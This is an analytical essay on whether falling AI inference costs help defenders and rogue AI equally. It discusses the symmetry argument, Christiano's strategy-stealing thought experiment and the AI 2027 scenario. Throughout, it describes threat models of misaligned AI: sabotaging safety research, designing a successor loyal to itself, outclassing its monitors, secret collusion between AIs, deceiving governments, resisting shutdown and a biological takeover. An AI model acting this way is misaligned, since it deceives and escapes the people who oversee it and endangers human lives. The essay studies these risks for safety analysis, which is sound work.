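# Whether cheaper AI inference helps defenders and rogue AI equally

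## Why cheaper AI might leave the balance unchanged

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. Defenders are the people, institutions and other AI systems that try to prevent or stop harm by rogue AI or other attackers. How much damage a rogue AI could do depends on how capable it is and how many copies of it are running. A hundred thousand programs with the skills of a good engineer, working together, could do far more damage than one. The number of copies depends on computing power, and a given amount of computing power runs more AI every year. Researchers disagree about whether this helps rogue AI or leaves the balance between rogue AI and defenders unchanged.

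Developers first train a model, a long and expensive computation that sets the model's internal parameters. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, and it uses computing power every time. The model's owner can run many copies of it at once. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call each running copy a "model instance" and tie the number of instances to the available supply of computing power, or "compute".

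In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents could run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. Working for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, they projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many top-end processors that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents one processor can run. For today's most capable models, the result was a workforce with the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware would run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

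Companies and governments will own nearly all of that hardware. A rogue AI would have to rent or steal its share, and the owners can cut off a customer or switch off a machine. So even a very capable rogue AI might hold only a few thousand chips while its opponents hold millions. Scarce computing power therefore seemed to limit the danger by capping the number of copies a rogue AI could run, however capable each copy was. But the cap also depends on inference efficiency, the amount of AI work of a given quality that one unit of computing power yields. If efficiency rises tenfold, the same few thousand chips can run ten times as many copies.

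### How fast inference gets cheaper

The best-known figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year, over the last three years. Its main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could score 75 percent on the exam at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for four hundredths of a cent per question. That is a 725-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average pace.

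The decline in cost also slows over time, which the average doesn't show. Just after a model first reaches a level of performance, the cost of that level falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level before competition and better technology bring the price down.

If they are right, part of the fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins, so price is not a clean measure of inference efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, also traces it to economic forces as well as to better hardware and algorithms. Earlier estimates that it cites range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance, so the exact number deserves caution. The difference between price and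 efficiency matters because a rogue AI that rents servers pays the market price and gains from thinner margins, while one that runs on stolen chips gains only when each chip does more work.

A narrower measure gives a smaller figure than 13-fold. In Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI compares the capacity for running AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold, with raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. That works out to about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of raw computing power. The comparison with the 13-fold figure is rough, because a benchmark score also gets cheaper when developers train a smaller model that can reach it. Developers also improve their best models partly by using more computation on each request. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that each copy then needs more computing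 power, so fewer copies can run at once. Cheaper inference therefore allows more copies of a given quality, but not necessarily more copies of the best model available.

### The symmetry argument

Optimists reply that defenders run AI too. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, proposes that intelligence can be measured, to a first approximation, in units of compute, which people can use for harm, for defense or for neutral, profit-driven purposes. Barak argues that order holds today because the resources behind defense far exceed those behind crime, terrorism and rogue states. AI can multiply what a given amount of resources achieves, but it can do so for attackers and defenders alike, so relative power matters most. North Korea, for example, might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is a poor and isolated state.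 Paul Christiano's thought experiment of a world 99 percent controlled by humans relies on the same reasoning.

The argument is easy to write as arithmetic. Let a side have computing power C, let it spend a share f of that power on the contest, and let one copy cost k units of computing power to run. The number of copies it has in the contest is

n = fC / k

Writing 1 for the defenders and 2 for the rogue AI, the ratio of the two sides' copies is

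n₁ / n₂ = (f₁C₁ / f₂C₂) × (k₂ / k₁)

If both sides run equally efficient models, k₁ and k₂ are equal and the last factor is 1. If an advance divides both costs by ten, the factor is still 1. The symmetry argument is that efficiency gains multiply both sides' AI labor equally, and so leave their relative strength unchanged.

In an invented example, the defenders have 1,000,000 chips and devote 5 percent of them to defense, while the rogue AI has 1,000 chips and uses them all. Each chip runs one copy until a new method makes inference ten times as efficient for everybody.

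| | Before the gain | After the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders' copies on defense | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Rogue AI's copies | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ratio | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Defenders' lead in copies | 49,000 | 490,000 |

The defenders have kept their relative lead, and their absolute lead has grown. But the rogue AI has gone from 1,000 copies to 10,000. People who fear rogue AI may focus on that row of the table, while optimists may focus on the row below it. Li and Bye equate the hours of 1.9 billion agents running nonstop with those of 8 billion full-time workers. At that rate, 10,000 copies work as many hours as about 42,000 people.

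Keeping the ratio of defensive to offensive effort constant helps only if that ratio was safe to begin with. Barak allows that the "safe ratios" could change, since AI may not amplify attack and defense by the same factor, but holds that the attackers' advantage is finite. In the comments under *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, Barak gave the defense a good chance if 5,000 biology experts worked to anticipate and prepare for whatever 50 others might do to cause harm. Another participant doubted this, and thought that defending against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, might take well over 100 times the attackers' effort. Barak, who is not a biologist, did not press the point. If the doubter is right about even one such weapon, the ratio in Barak's example was never safe, and a tenfold gain for both sides would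 leave the defense still losing.

### Offense, defense and moving first

How large a ratio the defenders need depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, at given levels of investment on each side. The concept comes from the study of war between states. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) stresses that there is a separate balance for each objective, form of conflict and set of actors. One technology could favor the defenders of computer networks while another favors the makers of bioweapons.

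Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a contest by a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Older definitions were simpler. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of attacker to defender investment needed for the attacker to win, so if it takes $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes $6 million will also be just enough against $2 million. The symmetry argument needs a similar assumption, that if a gain multiplies both sides' labor by g, F(gA, gD) equals F(A, D) for every g. The definition of a contest doesn't guarantee this, and it fails in Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model of attackers and defenders searching for software flaws.

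First-mover advantage is separate from the offense-defense balance. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article founded much of this literature, distinguished two things people mean when they call attack easy: that a dollar spent on attack goes further than a dollar spent on defense, and that whoever moves first in a conflict profits from doing so. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for treating the second as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. A slightly broader definition is useful for AI: what a side gains by having a capability before the other side does. This advantage and the offense-defense balance can favor different sides. A tool that finds software flaws may favor defenders once everyone has it, because they can repair what they find, and still be a disaster if attackers have it to themselves for a month.

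### Five assumptions behind the constant ratio

The arithmetic is correct. For it to settle the question about rogue AI, five further things have to be true.

1. Both sides get the gain at the same time. If the rogue AI in the example gets it first, the ratio drops to 5 to 1 until the defenders catch up; if the defenders get it first, the ratio rises to 500 to 1. Pilz and colleagues give some reason to expect the second, though they write about the efficiency of training. Cheaper training lets more actors afford a given level of performance, but it also buys a better model for those who already spend the most, so the largest investors tend to reach each new capability before anyone else. They also keep many of their algorithmic advances secret. On the other hand, developers sometimes publish their models' parameters, spies may steal them, and a rogue AI that escaped from a leading laboratory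 might take the newest methods along.

2. Only the ratio decides the outcome. Some projects take a certain amount of work no matter how many opponents there are. Suppose that planning a particular attack takes 5,000 copies one month (again an invented number). A rogue AI with 1,000 copies needs five months, in which a great deal can go wrong for it. With 10,000 copies it needs about two weeks. Barak expects the costs of very large attacks to rise faster than their size, so that ten times the copies would buy less than ten times the damage. That would soften the problem without removing it.

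3. The share spent on defense holds. A rogue AI can put everything it has into the contest, whereas the defenders have businesses to run. If they respond to a tenfold gain by keeping the same 50,000 copies on defense and moving the freed chips to paying work, f falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and the ratio from 50 to 1 to 5 to 1. No one would have decided to weaken the defense; it would simply have stayed the same size. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times. That is a proposal, and the symmetry argument needs it to be a fact.

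4. Added labor becomes protection in time. A copy that finds a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use, has not yet protected anyone. Somebody has to write a patch, the change to the software that removes the flaw, and the owners of the affected machines have to install it. Barak makes this point against the hope that a brilliant AI scientist will solve safety, observing that better discovery of flaws would not help without a system for delivering trustworthy patches. Old habits can last for decades. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints of files, in 1996; practical attacks emerged in 2004; many systems still used it as late as 2020.

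5. The defenders' copies are on the defenders' side. Suppose that all 1,000,000 of the defenders' chips run copies, most of them doing ordinary commercial work, and that 5 percent of these copies go over to the rogue AI. It then has 51,000 copies against 47,500 on defense, and further efficiency gains preserve that ratio just as faithfully as the old one. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expected the most powerful AIs at any given time to be misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their developers intended, because companies that take the trouble to align their systems will move more slowly. Barak answered that customers need AI they can rely on, which gives companies a commercial reason to spend more on alignment. The reply was that an AI which only pretended to share its developers' goals would also be very useful, or would appear so, until it was too late. Barak's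 incentive is real, but it acts on behavior that customers can see.

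## Paul Christiano's thought experiment of a world 99 percent in human hands

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a well-known argument for a constant ratio in the essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines a rogue AI that controls 1 percent of the world's resources (computers, money, land, minerals and so on) while humans control the other 99 percent. The humans split into 99 groups, each with as much as the rogue AI has. Each group then follows the same kind of plan as the rogue AI for gaining influence over the long-run future. By symmetry, each of the 100 equal contestants should expect 1 percent of the influence, so the humans keep their 99 percent.

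The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In certain symmetric games, no strategy can guarantee the second player a win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same strategy. The first player doesn't need to see the second player use it first.

By "flexible" influence, Christiano means influence that its owners can decide later how to use. Money, computing power and political standing are examples, since they are useful for many goals. People need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want from the next million years, whereas a rogue AI may know exactly what it wants, such as as many paperclips as possible. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any plan an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous plan that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

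### The theorem behind the argument

Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who had proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. A unit-sum game is one in which the players' shares are never negative and always add up to 1. It is symmetric if swapping two players only swaps their shares. Taylor considered a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. She proved that if the coalition knows its opponents' policy, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown facts about the environment are. Setting k = 100 gives the 99 percent in Christiano's thought experiment.

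The proof starts with the small coalition's policy π, a possibly random rule that gives each member an action. The large coalition forms k − 1 groups the size of the small one, and each group draws its actions independently from π. Any players left over do as they like. Together with the small coalition, that makes k groups of the same size following the same policy, so by symmetry their expected shares are equal. Since all the shares add up to 1, the small coalition's expected share is at most 1/k.

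Taylor's theorem is a better foundation than the ratio arithmetic, which holds only if multiplying both sides' labor by the same factor leaves the outcome unchanged. The theorem doesn't need that assumption. It applies whether each chip runs one copy or a thousand, and however steeply the returns to AI labor rise or fall, because the rogue AI faces 99 equal players either way. Cheaper inference can therefore hurt the majority in this setting only by making the game less symmetric, destroying part of what the players are dividing, or taking away the humans' majority.

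The theorem guarantees nothing to a coalition with less than half of the players. Taylor gives an example in which everyone picks a number and the players who picked the most popular one share the prize. A majority can agree on a random number, and the outsiders, who have to guess it, get almost nothing. Even a majority may get less than its proportional share. A reader pointed out that in some games a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players cannot secure more than half.

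Taylor also acknowledged that everyone in the game has the same actions available, whereas in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on where a group is and what it already has. To copy a rival's policy, a group would have to interpret it as a way of turning circumstances into resources, and Taylor saw no obvious way to do that.

### Where the two sides differ

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Some, such as values that drift over generations, have little to do with the amount of AI labor, but unsolved alignment, the failure he found most salient, has a great deal to do with it. A group that can't trust its AI systems must restrict them to simple tasks, slow them down with checks or do without them. If this makes the humans' resources half as productive as the rogue AI's, their 99 units do the work of 49.5, and the AI's expected share rises from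 1 percent to about 2. A tenfold gain in inference efficiency doesn't change that figure if AI also does the checking and the checks get cheaper at the same rate. If people do the checking, the handicap grows with every gain because they don't get faster along with the AI.

Humans are also fragile because they need food, clean air and freedom from disease, whereas a rogue AI needs electricity and working machines. It could start a pandemic or a famine that its own copies would survive, and the 99 groups could not do the same to it. Cheaper inference helps both sides with the intellectual work, since more copies can work on designing pathogens or vaccines. But defenders must still manufacture the vaccines and get them to eight billion people, while the rogue AI needs fewer machines to run a workforce of a given size. On balance, this asymmetry probably gets worse as inference gets cheaper.

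Threats are another strategy that a majority may be unable to copy. An AI with 1 percent of the world's resources might demand more computing power and threaten general destruction if it doesn't get it. The humans could make the same threat, but few would believe that they meant to ruin a world they almost entirely own. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to such a contest, because after a catastrophe the shares no longer add up to 1. More copies don't make a threat more believable, but they can give a small actor the means to carry it out, and one success may be enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "single domain theorem". It says that an attacker who wins in any one domain that suffices for takeover has broken the entire defense. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, but it explains why a 99-to-1 advantage in most kinds of conflict might not keep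 humans safe.

A rogue AI may also accept a risk of extinction that people would refuse. Christiano thought this was a minor problem because, in his view, causing extinction on purpose is much easier than causing it by accident. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, answered that some people do want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI systems to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

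Wei Dai later framed the problem as a small game. Two players, A and B, take turns choosing whether to press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60 percent chance that the player who pressed it wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. Each player values winning at 3 and a loss for both at 0. A values a victory by B at 2, while B values a victory by A at 0.

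A moves first and has to work out what B would do. If A passes, B will press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 that B expects from passing. So A can expect

- 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing,
- 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing,
- 2 from surrendering.

A surrenders, and B wins outright with the same button, because B is indifferent between both sides being ruined and A winning. These numbers fit a rogue AI less well than they fit two human rivals who could each live with the other's victory. If A also values the opponent's victory at 0, A presses the button at once, and the world faces a 40 percent chance of ruin. In both versions, extra copies on both sides would change the choice only if they changed the odds or the payoffs.

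Some defenders of the assumption accept all this but argue that it matters less than it seems. If alignment were completely solved, they say, a contest over the long-run future would be close to unit-sum for people who care mostly about the resources of the universe, because a conflict would use up only a small part of those resources. They may be right about the resources, but their argument is less reassuring to anyone who also cares about surviving the century.

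The rogue AI's remaining advantage is coordination. Copies of one model that share a goal have little to negotiate about, and simple goals are easier to unite around than people's complicated, conflicting ones. This advantage matters less in Taylor's proof, because the 99 groups never have to cooperate with each other. Each needs only as much internal coordination as the rogue AI has. A group with trustworthy AI systems could leave most of the work to them and grow from 1,000 copies to 10,000 as smoothly as the rogue AI, but a group that has to take every disputed question back to a committee could not.

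### When people spend less on the long term

Christiano's last category concerns what people want. A rogue AI might devote everything it has to the distant future, while humans also want houses, holidays and medical care. Let f be the fraction of human resources that goes into gaining long-run influence. In the symmetric model, the rogue AI's share of the influence is then

1 / (1 + 99f)

| Fraction humans spend on the long term | Human units against the AI's 1 | AI's share of the influence |
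| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 99 | 1% |
| Half | 49.5 | 2% |
| A tenth | 9.9 | 9% |
| A hundredth | 0.99 | 50% |

Christiano answered by counting only people's preferences about the long term. By that measure humans start with less than 99 percent, which gives the rogue AI a one-time advantage, but the two sides then compete as before. Wei Dai found this "too glib" because people might decide, after proper reflection, that they should have cared much more about the long term. By then, a one-time advantage could have lost them a large part of what the universe had to offer. Christiano didn't dispute that people might neglect the future. He was particularly concerned that some would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

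Cheaper inference doesn't change the table if f stays the same. But people might respond to a tenfold gain by doing no more for the future than before, like the defenders who moved their freed chips to paying work. That would cut f from a tenth to a hundredth and raise the rogue AI's share from 9 percent to 50 percent. The gain could also raise f, because people may choose to save more once they are richer.

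### Strategies that people do not understand

Wei Dai's main objection applies even to AI systems that do just what their users want. Christiano hopes for AI that is "corrigible", meaning roughly that it keeps people informed and lets them correct it or switch it off. Such an AI relies on its user's judgment. A rogue AI doesn't have to, and may follow a long-term plan that no human could understand. An AI that defers to people may be unable to match such a plan, because they couldn't recognize it as good.

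Christiano replied that the aligned AI only needs to search for plans as well as the rogue AI does, using the same facts about how to acquire influence. It doesn't need to see or copy the rogue AI's plan. Wei Dai still objected that the rogue AI searches for the best route to a fixed goal, while the aligned AI has no such goal, only a user with wishes about the near future. Christiano answered that those wishes can be broad. A user might ask an AI to make money and keep it under the user's control, or to gain influence that will be useful later. Even if the AI understands nothing else about the user, it can look for a strategy that would serve a wide range of long-term goals.

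Wei Dai replied with a comparison to chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may know that the program is getting the better position and still be unable to stop it. The player can compete only by handing every move to another program that plays to win, and is then no longer really playing.

The disagreement is about what it means to respect a person's wishes. Christiano meant the wishes people would have on reflection, including what they would then count as being in control. Wei Dai observed that an AI acting on its own estimate of those wishes might ignore someone who was physically trying to switch it off. Christiano conceded that it might be wise to make the AI obey correction anyway, in case its estimate was wrong. But doing so brings back some of the disadvantage that the argument was supposed to remove. Christiano left the discussion for lack of time, and nobody there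 answered the chess example.

Lower inference costs make this problem more pressing. If people have to understand each important decision the defenders make, a tenfold drop in cost lets the rogue AI make ten times as many decisions, while the defenders get a longer queue for approval. Christiano's wider research program offers a partial solution, in which other AI systems help a person judge proposals that the person could not judge alone. These assistants also get cheaper, but they speed up approval only if people can trust their advice, so the approach depends on solving much of the alignment problem.

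### Stopping a minority without copying it

Humans can secure a minimum share by splitting into 99 groups that each imitate the rogue AI. Christiano adds that in practice they could do better, for example by cooperating to shut it down. Even if the rogue AI's copies multiply tenfold, they still run on machines that other people can disconnect.

People have to find a rogue AI's machines before they can act against it. One commenter imagined a rogue AI whose best plan was a single first strike that nobody could block. Such a strike helps only whoever moves first, so the victims would gain nothing by copying it afterwards. The human counterpart would be to destroy the rogue AI with overwhelming force, which requires people to know that it exists. Efficient inference makes it harder to find, because a workforce of a given size fits into fewer machines. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity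 evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that a very large population of AIs could run in a small space, perhaps underground, or spread itself over many sites, including computers whose owners did not know it was there.

### If most of the copies share one flaw

Karnofsky's larger point was that the 99 percent might not be in human hands. He estimated that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. Li and Bye later estimated that today's best models could supply a workforce of the same order of magnitude. Karnofsky expected the copies to find ways to run even more copies on the same hardware.

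Karnofsky wrote that a balance of power among companies and governments with their own AI would not protect civilization if AIs collectively have goals different from those of humans and are willing to work together against them. He was answering a common objection that this balance would stop any one company or government from bringing down civilization, which he accepted as an answer to many stories about dangerous technology. If a thousand companies each have a million AI copies and all the copies would take the same side, the companies don't balance one another, and the comparison that matters is between AIs and humans.

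Copies of one model are likely to have the same faults, since they run on the same internal parameters. *The polarity problem*, an essay on whether a world with one dominant AI would be safer than a world with several, opens with a thought experiment in which every new AGI (an AI with broadly human abilities) has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of 20 AGIs is aligned is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. For 100 AGIs it is about 0.003 percent, and on average ten of them would be aligned. But if the 100 are copies of a single model, they are either all aligned or all misaligned, so the chance that none is aligned is 90 percent.

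The real situation lies somewhere between these cases, with a handful of leading developers using similar methods. Cheaper inference doesn't move it toward the safer case, because running more copies of existing models gives no new chance to get alignment right. If all the defenders share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't protect against it.

A shared fault doesn't by itself make AIs conspire, however. Another participant in these debates asked how AIs with hostile aims would come to trust each other, and argued that most methods they could use would also help their overseers. For example, if they exchange plans by email, a human can pose as an AI and ask for them. Building trust between AIs and aligning them may therefore be related problems, and if the first is easy, the second might also be easier than it looks. This is a reasonable doubt about Karnofsky's scenario, though identical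 copies may need less communication than unrelated AIs do, because each can guess what the others would decide.

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky also raised the hopeful possibility that aligning AI of about human level would turn out to be cheap and easy. Aligned AIs would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could help contain them. But he also thought it plausible that alignment would be "fiendishly hard". Cheap inference would allow more copies to run of whichever kind of AI developers had built, aligned or misaligned.

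### What societies would permit

Even if the hopeful case holds and most AI systems work for people, those people must still let them act. Steven Byrnes considered this question in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) and was pessimistic. Careful owners want their AI to obey the law, respect social norms and leave important decisions to humans, while a rogue AI has no such restraints. Defenses strong enough to stop one might be illegal, or so far outside ordinary politics that no government would approve them, even if an aligned AI had worked out every detail.

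*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the legal positions a defensive AI could hold. An AI owned by a security company may protect its clients' systems but has few rights on other servers. A police AI has wider powers, but only inside its own country and only after somebody has broken a law, so it could do little about an AI that gained power by lawful persuasion. Armies and secret services can operate abroad, but they risk starting a war. An AI that took over the functions of the state could do whatever the constitution allowed, but people would have to trust it completely. Legislators could loosen the rules for all of these, but looser rules for powerful AI are themselves dangerous.

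The law helps defenders too. They can raise money openly, hire people, address the public and call on the authorities, while a rogue AI has to steal, deceive or hide to get the same things. It's hard to say which advantage is greater, and the answer probably differs between a slow contest for economic power and an attack that lasts a weekend. Either way, cheaper inference affects the two sides differently. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets both the police and the rogue AI run ten times as many copies, but the police copies are still limited to the same jurisdiction, while the rogue AI's copies are free to break into any server they can reach.

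Defenders may not feel free to act even where the law allows it. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd doubted that the people in charge of an aligned AI would have the nerve to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems, since that would come close to taking over the world. Their AI might persuade them by explaining what would happen otherwise. Herd thought governments were more likely to act than companies, but a government that used its AI to shut down a rival's would also run a higher risk of nuclear war.

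## The AI 2027 scenario and Vitalik Buterin's reply

Christiano's rogue AI starts with 1 percent of the world's resources. The dangerous AI in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, starts with much more. It runs on the computers of the world's leading AI company, whose managers trust it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the same technical progress would give the rest of the world strong defenses. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about who would build those defenses and whether they would be ready in time.

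AI 2027 tells a single detailed story and doesn't claim that every detail is likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague stories are more likely to come true, but detailed ones offer specific hypotheses. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

### How the leading AI wins

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a fifth of the world's AI computing power by the summer of 2027 and runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model, Agent-3. The copies do most of the research, which goes 25 times as fast as it would with people alone. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, has a tenth of the world's computing power, a stolen OpenBrain model and a tenfold research speedup, and in August it is two months behind OpenBrain. Other American companies are about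 six months behind, since the models they release in July only approach what OpenBrain had in January.

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, and it treats its developers' rules as an annoying constraint. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

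A footnote describes a gain in inference efficiency that benefits only one side. Agent-5 is much more capable than Agent-3 and Agent-4, and also cheaper to run. OpenBrain can hardly justify paying more for a worse model, so it leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is hopelessly outclassed. The discoveries behind Agent-5 might also have made a cheaper and smarter Agent-3 possible, but Agent-3 doesn't understand them well enough to build one, and nobody could trust Agent-4 or Agent-5 to build the model that would monitor them.

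Another footnote gives the numbers for a rough calculation. If OpenBrain uses 1 percent of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitor needs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, it can check a tenth of Agent-4's work. That share stays the same if both models become ten times more efficient. But if only Agent-4 does, and OpenBrain uses the freed computing power to run more copies of it, the monitor can check only a hundredth.

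Agent-5 does not attack immediately. By mid-2028 it controls OpenBrain's computers almost without supervision, and most senior officials rely on its advice. It has secretly agreed with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, to support each other against humans. Each AI persuades its government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. By the end of the year, new industrial zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which inherits its predecessors' goals and has no rival. In mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons and the survivors with drones.

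In an alternative ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain makes up for this by taking over most of its American competitors' computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. Humanity survives partly because the side with the safer AI could get much more hardware.

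### Whether everyone else would stand still

Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same, even though its timeline includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He expects slower progress but, for the sake of argument, assumes both sides have the scenario's technology. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

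Buterin's description of the scenario isn't quite right. OpenBrain's rivals keep advancing, and DeepCent is still only three months behind in November 2027. The defenders lack a strong AI that they can trust. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that nearly all the wonderful technology of 2028 and 2029 comes from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, which are working together. He imagined that the leading companies would buy, join or crush their competitors during 2028, although the published ending in which humanity dies doesn't include this. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if one defensive technology could stop the takeover, the AIs could fail to develop it or deliver a poor version.

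Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeover, thought this would be risky for the AI. OpenBrain's employees could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts had found, the employees would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubted that the employees would agree on what the omission meant. A misaligned AI could make a show of working on many defensive projects and neglect only those that threatened its plans, and some people would always find its priorities reasonable. Davidson agreed that OpenBrain probably wouldn't run the test. It would take little work, though, and would be most useful before managers had decided to trust the AI.

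### Disease

Buterin thinks the biological attack in the story would probably fail to kill everyone. He estimates that better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these reductions come to 18-fold, within the 10- to 20-fold range he gives for all the measures combined. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, including measles, could then spread.

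Epidemiologists commonly estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if that number falls below 1. An 18-fold reduction is just about enough, but a 10-fold reduction leaves the number between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles keeps spreading. If half of all infections happened in places without the new equipment, cleaner air would reduce transmission by a factor of only 1.6, and the whole package by about 7. That would still easily stop seasonal influenza, but nobody can say in advance whether it would stop an engineered disease.

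He would also install devices that look for unknown viruses in the environment, which would make it hard for a disease to spread around the world unnoticed. He admits that his measures don't cover mirror life or tiny killer drones, and that a biological war fought by AI would be extremely dangerous in any case. But he argues that defenders might not need to win. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would even partly fail might deter it.

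Kokotajlo accepted that real events would be messier than the story's clean victory, and that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack. But in the story, Consensus-1 also has both superpowers' robots and drones by 2030, so a country that survived the disease would still have to beat them.

Deterrence is more likely to work earlier in the scenario. In December 2027, Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. Better defenses at that point might make it wait longer. Whether the delay would save anyone depends on how people used it, and in the scenario they use the time to hand over more control.

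### Computer security

Buterin also believes that computer security will eventually favor the defense. At first, attackers with an AI that no one else has will find many vulnerabilities. Once such tools are openly available, developers can use them to find flaws in a program before releasing it. He expects flaws to remain in less important software, where companies would rather add features, and in programs whose purpose is hard to define precisely. In his view, neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive. If 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't make those secure, he argues, superintelligence would be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes.

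As evidence, Buterin cites a survey he had an AI tool compile, which shows the number of bugs per thousand lines of code falling. Even if the trend is right, the total number of bugs would stay the same if the rate fell tenfold while companies wrote ten times as much code. His argument is stronger for small, critical systems, whose owners can choose to keep the code short and check all of it.

OpenBrain already uses AI to defend itself much as Buterin recommends. Some copies of Agent-4 constantly search the company's network for vulnerabilities, and others repair them. This probably keeps Chinese hackers out, but it doesn't protect OpenBrain from Agent-4, which people have put in charge of the defenses. Buterin's remedy is to spread control of physical security among many local authorities that don't all depend on one AI. He thinks governments might do this, or might get lazy and all buy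 from the same supplier.

### Persuasion

None of these defenses would help if an AI persuaded people that they didn't need them. Buterin suggests a more fragmented media landscape, so that no one can dominate it, and AI that runs on people's own devices and acts in their interests. An early example he mentions is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. A person facing a highly persuasive AI would then have help from an AI analyst that was only slightly less capable. He doubts that everyone could have such help by 2027, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, officials and key programmers did.

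Cheaper inference helps with this proposal, because a model that once needed a data center may later run on a phone, but it doesn't make the model loyal. Kokotajlo replied that in the story, no company ever learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent might have a model good enough to argue with OpenBrain's, but that model is misaligned too, and American leaders would be right not to trust it. Lifland thought it might matter more whether people could learn by 2028 to tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one. The AIs would have to keep people from learning how, perhaps for a long time.

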